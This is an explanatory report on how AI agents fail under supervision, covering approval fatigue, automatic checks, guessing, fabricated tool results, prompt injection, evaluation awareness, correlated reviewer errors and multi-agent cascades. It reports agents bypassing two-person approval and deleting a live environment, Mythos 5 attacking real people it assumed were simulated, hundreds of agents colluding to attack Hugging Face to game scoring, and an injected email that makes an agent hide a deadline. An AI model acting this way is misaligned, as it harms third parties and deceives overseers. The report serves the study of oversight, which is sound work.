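Approval rules can fail even if nobody is careless. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let the agent bypass that rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards. An agent with its own account and no approval rights could not have used the engineer's authority.

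The person harmed may have had no contact with the agent. In another incident, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The user hadn't asked for the removal, and the stranger had no way to object.

Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible, because the configuration determines what people can see, stop and undo. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how courts should divide the blame between users, employers, model developers and hosting companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes legal liability for many AI-related harms as unclear. Investigators would at least need to know what the approval request showed, how long the reviewer had, and whether rejecting it would have stopped the action.

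One proposed remedy for automation bias is to make people more accountable. But accountability can't help a reviewer who lacks the information to spot the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that long lists of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability". A company could then blame its reviewer for missing something that almost anyone would have missed.

### Fewer requests and automatic checks

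Most of these problems depend on how companies arrange supervision, so arranging it better might reduce them. The evidence is stronger for automatic checks than for better displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display.

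Claude Code now uses an automatic check, called auto mode, by default on most plans. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step then reasons about them. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

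In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

The check does worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions.

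The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 200 requests a day, four of them dangerous. The filter is assumed to work as well there as it did in Anthropic's own tests, where it flagged 93.4 percent of the 52 unwanted actions and 8.5 percent of ordinary ones.

| Arrangement | Requests a person sees | Dangerous actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 200 | 3.7 |
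| The same, with breaks that fully restore attention after every 50 | 200 | 3.3 |
| The fast filter selects requests for a person who catches 17% | about 20 | 3.4 |
| The fast filter selects requests for a person who catches half | about 20 | 2.1 |
| The full automatic check decides alone | 0 | 0.7 |

Cutting the number of requests by 90 percent therefore does little unless the reviewer also becomes more attentive. That may well happen, because nearly one in five of the remaining requests would be dangerous, up from one in 50. The reviewer would still have to catch about 89 percent of the dangerous requests to match the automatic check.

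The choice of which cases to send to a person also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while the other needed 29.6 percent. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a program to also account for the reviewer's workload, so that a hard case might go to a fresh expert but not to a tired one. This beat methods that treat people as equally reliable all day, though the experts were again simulated.

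Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that relies on such reviews should test how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which test whether employees accept bad output from an AI system. Feedback from these drills may help, since participants in the Python experiment resolved 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent after seeing their results, though practice could also explain the gain. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A drill can avoid this by changing only the text of a request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and telling the reviewer immediately afterwards.

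## Which failures of a single agent have no human counterpart?

Supervisors learned what errors look like from people, so they are most likely to overlook errors that people don't make. Several agent failures seem to be of this kind, such as inventing a fact, obeying a sentence on a web page, or doing expert work and then failing at something easy. Comparing each with the closest human behavior shows whether it is new. A failure is new in kind if no competent person fails that way, and new only in degree if people do the same thing less often or more slowly.

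### Guessing

A person who says something false may be lying, meaning they know it is false and want someone to believe it. Some patients with memory damage confabulate, filling a gap with a false memory that they believe. A student in an exam may do neither and guess, because a blank answer earns no marks.

Models may guess for the same reason as the student. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank, and takes off k points for a wrong answer. A guess that has probability p of being right earns, on average:

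p − k × (1 − p)

If a grader doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess is worth making, so training with that grader would reward a model for never admitting ignorance. If the grader instead deducts one point for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its guess rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

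| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, so out of 100 questions it would give about 5 wrong answers and decline about 37. A model that knew just as much but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so guessing isn't a sign of poor knowledge. Such large differences in guessing between leading models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce it.

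### Invented tool results

An agent can look up many facts that it doesn't know, but it may skip the lookup or misreport the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a value chosen to differ from the one a model might remember. The model could answer the other 250 without a tool. The table shows the range across 19 models, none of them late-2026 flagships.

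| Failure | What the model does | Share of relevant tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool | Makes no valid call when it needs one | 11.8–28.5% |
| Ignored result | Calls the tool but doesn't use what it returned | 0.7–30.4% |
| Invented output | Adds details that the tool didn't return | 0.1–2.4% |
| Unnecessary call | Calls a tool for a question that needs none | 0–98.4% |

The two Llama 3.1 models made many unnecessary tool calls, while the other 17 models made them in at most 1.6 percent of cases. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3 percent of the tasks that needed a tool.

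Invention looks rare here, partly because Soni counts it only after a model has called a tool. Two small models outside the main ranking made no valid tool calls, yet some of their answers cited a tool and gave plausible values. Soni classes these answers as skipped tools rather than as invention. The software that reads tool calls may also have missed some calls from one of the two models.

The tools in ToolFailBench always worked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. An agent had to report an exact value, such as a bank balance, that only one internal tool could supply, and the tool never returned a usable answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, misled the user in 14.1 percent of 688 cases, either by giving a value anyway or by blaming a restriction that didn't exist.

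When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported success but the value was missing or unusable, the model misled the user in an average of 18.8 percent of cases. The rate was highest, at 45.3 percent, when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure probably overstates how often the model invented something, because repeating the placeholder as if it were the answer also counted as fabrication, though few users would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a real value.

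Sethi and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt requiring the agent to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The rate fell to 0.87 percent. The model could evidently detect the failure when required to check, whereas a patient who confabulates can't tell that a memory is missing. There is also no sign of an intent to deceive, which distinguishes this failure from lying.

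A closer comparison is a clerk filling in a form that has no box for "reading not available". None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the agent should do when a tool failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, also found that clearer reporting rules help. A strict policy on what evidence a claim needs cut the rate of invented details after a tool failure from 28.3 to 0.8 percent and raised the share of useful replies from 74.9 to 98.8 percent. Fabrication therefore has a human counterpart, and clearer reporting rules help people as well as agents.

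### Prompt injection

Prompt injection has no close human counterpart. It works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn what they mean. Developers train models to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request, which makes models less likely to obey instructions planted in that output but doesn't rule it out.

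Ordinary software once had a similar problem. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Separating instructions from other text is much harder with an agent, because its user may want it to follow instructions it reads, such as the steps on a web page for installing a program.

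The nearest human counterpart is an employee who falls for a forged message, like the finance worker at Arup. But the fraudsters had to convince that worker that the chief financial officer wanted the payment. An employee who finds an order addressed to "whoever reads this" in an advertisement will normally ignore it, because they already know who they work for and what an advertisement is, whereas an agent has to work out both from the text.

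Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a case of this kind. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and one of them is a fake marketing message with a hidden instruction. The agent marks an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

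In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to cause such failures in 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Every model failed at times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues stress that real attackers would succeed less often than the participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 8 attempts for an even chance of fooling Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 140 for Claude Opus 4.5.

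Other tests give very different rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covered many older models, 15 to 20 percent of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the scoring method. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports Google's figure of 0 percent for its new model. Such a result applies only to the attacks in the test. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods have broken defences that had a reported attack success rate of zero.

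Prompt injection is a new kind of failure, though the damage can look just like fraud. Employees can learn to confirm a suspicious request with the supposed sender, but an agent may not notice that there is anything to confirm. It is therefore safer to limit what an agent can do after it reads text from strangers. For example, an agent that only summarises incoming email doesn't need permission to send or delete messages.

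### Expert work and basic errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that existing safeguards are designed for the way people err. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospitals count surgical instruments so that none stays inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders identify several patterns that make human errors fairly easy to anticipate:

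- People's errors cluster at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong.
- Errors become more common with tiredness and distraction.
- People who make mistakes in a subject often know that they are weak in it and will say so.

According to Schneier and Sanders, language models make mistakes differently from people. Their mistakes are spread across all subjects, and the models are as confident when wrong as when right. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Safeguards built for people will therefore miss some of these mistakes, so developers need either new safeguards or models whose mistakes are more like people's.

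Qualifications are another safeguard of this kind. An exam can test only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but people who have the skills it tests usually have many of the others too. Passing the same exam is much weaker evidence of a model's competence if the model's abilities are less closely linked.

Nearly two years later, parts of the argument need correcting. Errors do cluster, though not always where a supervisor would expect. Among the 17 ToolFailBench models that rarely made unnecessary calls, the median rate of ignoring a tool's result was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures interfere with the use of the tool's answer, but the choice of test values may also explain part of the gap. Whether the claim about confidence holds now depends on the model. Gemini 4 Argon declines nearly all the questions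 it can't answer, while GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on most of those it can't answer.

The strongest models' errors have also become less absurd. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work teams had done with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant research and overrating the novelty of small variations.

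Human researchers do both of these things too. Mythos 5.2's errors are more like those of an overconfident colleague than those of a machine that gets basic facts wrong, such as what goats eat. They can be harder to catch than an absurd answer, which anyone can spot, because it may take an expert to notice a weak citation in three weeks' worth of work.

An upgrade can also improve a model overall while making it worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on a broad index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who improves at the job rarely becomes that much worse at one part of it overnight. A company should therefore repeat its own tests after every upgrade, including tests of tasks the old model did well.

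On this evidence, people have uneven abilities too, but agents' abilities are more uneven. A brilliant surgeon can be hopeless at paperwork, but colleagues soon learn that and can expect it to stay true. Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a safeguard that people would not put up with. This helps if the errors vary with the wording, but a model that is wrong about the subject itself may give the same wrong answer every time.

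### Loops, memory loss and speed

Some agents get stuck repeating themselves. In ToolFailBench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B fell into repetition in 34 of 1,000 runs. Soni had set the models to always choose the most probable next token. When the choice was partly random, the number fell to 22, though that difference could be due to chance. The repetition probably has the same cause as self-conditioning, since each repetition in the context makes another more probable.

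Some people with brain damage also repeat an action long after it has stopped making sense, which neurologists call perseveration. Healthy people do it briefly, such as when they keep pressing a lift button, but boredom or frustration soon stops them. Claude Mythos Preview's 847 attempts to get around a broken tool are an extreme case of the same thing. Loops of actions are therefore new only in degree, but it is hard to imagine a competent worker writing the same sentence until someone intervenes. A scaffold can easily stop both kinds of loop by counting identical outputs and ending the run.

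Memory loss between sessions has a medical parallel. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he kept much of what he had known before. An agent without saved notes likewise starts each session with what it learned in training and nothing from earlier sessions. A workplace has a milder version of this problem when a different temporary worker arrives each morning. Good handover notes help both temporary workers and agents.

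The comparison with temporary workers leaves out that people learn from accidents. An engineer who has deleted a live database will probably be careful with deletions for years. An agent that did so yesterday is just as likely to do it today, unless someone changes its instructions, permissions or training. A reprimand has no effect after the session ends. An organisation therefore has to record the lesson somewhere every later session will use, preferably in the permissions.

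Speed is the weakest candidate for a new failure, because people with powerful tools can already destroy data too fast for anyone to intervene. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, ran a deletion command on the wrong server. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

Agents also make the decisions leading up to a command faster than people do. An engineer hunting for a password has several minutes to reconsider or mention the plan to a colleague, while an agent can find a key and use it almost immediately, as happened at PocketOS. This is a difference of degree, but it removes a pause in which people sometimes catch their own mistakes.

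### Suspicion of being tested

People often behave better when they think someone is checking. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an auditor. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

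A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where evidence from inside the model linked the suspicion of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of transcripts. The share was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of the suspicion.

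A model can also make the opposite error and mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

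People can also be unsure whether a situation is real or a test. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers reported a hijacking to the US air defence, the person who took the call asked whether it was "real-world or exercise", and the controllers answered that it was real. An agent can ask too, but a tester could have written the reply and everything else in its context. So although people also behave differently in tests, having almost no independent way to tell whether something is a test is peculiar to agents.

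It is therefore safer for an agent to act as if the consequences might be real, as Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage. Järviniemi and colleagues add that evaluators should treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 reasoned this way both in their simulations and in July, when it targeted real people.

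## What goes wrong when many copies of one model work together?

Companies often have a second agent review an agent's work to catch errors. Organisations do the same with people, as when a second pharmacist checks a prescription or a large payment needs two signatures. Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes that such safeguards are largely independent, so if one misses a fault, another will probably catch it.

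The assumption that safeguards fail independently can be wrong. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to the Bahamas lost power in all three engines because maintenance staff had left the same small seals off each one and the oil leaked out. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards all fail for the same reason. Copies of one model have the same training, so they can fail together for many reasons.

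### The arithmetic of a second review

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the reviewers always miss the same faults, the formula for a miss rate p is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, 64 get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The first reviewer misses 100 faults, and the second catches 36 of those instead of 90.

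Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. A common measure converts n correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent reviewers, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

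The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

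Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the models read an ambiguous sentence the same way, since the "correct" answer was just what most people thought. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a different test with fixed answers. People's errors overlap too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes on questions like these are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

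Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, close to the figure in the worked example. On a second dataset, where the models were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

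The evidence is mixed on whether models from one company share more errors than models from different companies. The table adds figures from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product data.

| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
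| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The gap in *SynthAVE* is probably larger because some of its related judges differed only in their prompts. In the other two studies, switching to another company's model added little independence.

How often models make the same mistakes may depend more on their accuracy than on their origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after allowing for a shared developer. One possible reason is that the few errors good models still make are mostly on questions that mislead all models. However, when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was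 for weaker models, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on their main dataset.

### Leniency towards related models

A model reviewing a related model's work can also rate it too highly. This bias is hard to measure because when a model prefers answers from its own family, those answers may actually be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) solved this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open families compared pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own answers. Counting ties as half a win, answers from the Qwen family won 62 percent of their comparisons when a Qwen model judged them and 54 percent when models from other families did. All four families did better with judges from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing how each judge treated its own family's answers with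 how it treated other families' answers would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest family, look neutral.

The judges were most likely lenient toward text from their own model family because they could predict it more easily. Adjusting for predictability removed 61 percent of the effect in the statistical model. The judges' sensitivity to order was a worse fault than their leniency, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of cases.

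A model can be lenient when judging another model that makes the same errors, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. A judge that would have chosen the same wrong answer will mark it as right, so judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. But *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found no general tendency for judges to favour agents from their own vendor, although GPT-4o was somewhat lenient towards its own work in a small sample.

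### How an error passes from agent to agent

Suppose an agent needs the weather in London for an outdoor event but looks up Manchester by mistake. The tool returns a valid temperature. A second agent receives only the number and plans the catering, and a third orders supplies. The later agents see nothing unusual, and each adds work that depends on the error.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for errors that spread and grow stronger across a network of agents. It uses "monoculture collapse" for the failure of agents built on similar models that are all vulnerable to the same input. The institute's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, warns in an announcement by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents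 does not make a safe collection of agents".

In a revision of the AgentProp-Bench study, Gurram measured the first link of such a cascade inside a single agent. He changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, such as the city, and compared the result with an unaltered run of the same task. The share of final answers that were wrong rose from 52 to 75 percent. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26 to 71 percent, and agents rarely repeated the call with the right detail. These figures come from older models. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier estimate that errors spread about 62 percent of the time, because the scoring method was faulty.

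Three language models that graded the same runs missed almost all of the damage, reporting a rise of only 2.5 points. They had a description of each task but no correct answer to compare with. Three people who worked from the same descriptions also did badly. All three agreed on 91 of 100 runs, but in 18 cases their majority disagreed with a program that had the correct data. The data supported the program in 16 of those cases and the people in none. Sharing poor information can therefore cause people, as well as models, to fail together.

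In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) arranged three Qwen models into teams in six ways, including a chain, a vote and a debate, and gave them questions that required facts from several documents. A false statement in the input that all the agents shared cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4. Some of that difference is expected because more agents received the false statement, but the smaller drop shows how well a team can compensate for one member's error when the others have good information.

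The agent whose output changes most after a fault may only be passing on another agent's error. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each agent's output responds to errors in its input, and subtracted the change due to inherited errors. When they disabled one agent's function, this method identified that agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for picking the agent whose output changed most.

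### Mixed models and separate information

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude in a fresh session | 56 |
| Two by Claude in fresh sessions | 64 |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 |

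A second copy of Claude found 8 errors that the first had missed, while GPT-5.4 found 29. GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was the better reviewer, rather than because mixing models helps. It found 64 errors alone, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because most of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

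Hossain and colleagues found that strong models' errors were less correlated with those of weak models than with each other's. The error correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three best models on their own reached 93.3 percent, so adding more independent reviewers helps little if they are often wrong.

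Evidence for giving reviewers separate information is mixed. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed its work only slightly better in a fresh session than in the conversation that had produced it, and the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the original request from reviewers seemed to help the two weaker models but not the strongest. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the facts matters more. A reviewer that reopens the source document can catch errors that a reviewer with only the summary can't, even if both are the same model. In *Scaling sameness*, Gradient Institute recommends testing agreement between agents instead of trusting it.

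### The Hugging Face incident

Copies can also fail together by cooperating. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

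Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They sought a passing score anyway, which made the attack a collective form of reward hacking. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Hundreds of agents had inferred from the same published paper about the test that the scorer would examine how they had reached each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

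The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers. To gather information for the rest, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

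The investigation had limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the period it covered. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

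### Collusion and groupthink among copies

The incident resembles collusion, in which people secretly cooperate at someone else's expense. But human colluders usually want a share of the gain and worry that a partner will talk. Competition authorities exploit this by offering to spare the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses from punishment. That offer would have little effect on agents willing to fail their own task for the group.

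It also resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close group suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement. Some recruiters pressured other agents, and models can conform to a majority. But copies may also agree without any pressure, because each would have made the same choice alone. We can't separate these explanations using METR's records. To test them, researchers could show copies of an agent the same plan in a sealed simulation, telling some that nobody has joined and others that hundreds have. If about the same share joined in both cases, conformity would not be the main cause.

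Whether conspirators are different people or copies of one model affects how likely any of them is to report the plan. Suppose each of 700 people has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. Now suppose the conspirators are 700 copies of one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that its training makes it report such plans. The chance that all of them stay silent is 99 percent, however many copies take part.

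Real copies fall in between, since chance and different contexts lead them to different decisions. Several models took part in the incident, though one unreleased model played the main role. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a passage describing an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join. Human groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. A copy in that role would have the same knowledge and inclinations as the others, so a person or a different model would probably be a better choice.

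### A proof by dozens of agents

Large teams of copies can also work well together. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the proof took eleven days. People set some priorities and offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents divided the proof into smaller theorems, checked how other agents had stated them and proved them in parallel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that others could find and reuse it.

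These agents had the same training too, but their work went through Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean would have rejected a false step even if all the agents had believed it. A badly stated intermediate theorem could have wasted days of work, but it could not have made a false proof of the final theorem pass. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so the project compared its statement of the final theorem with an existing version in Lean's mathematics library.

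Software can offer a similar but weaker check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Building Linux is a demanding practical test, but a compiler can pass it and still contain errors.

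How the work is divided also matters. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, which discusses Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, reports that coordination became much harder once agents relied on each other's work. A large proof suits a team because an agent can use a theorem's statement before anyone has proved it. Agents planning an event together can't safely rely on each other's work in this way. If the first agent looks up the wrong city, another can catch the mistake fastest by rereading the original request.
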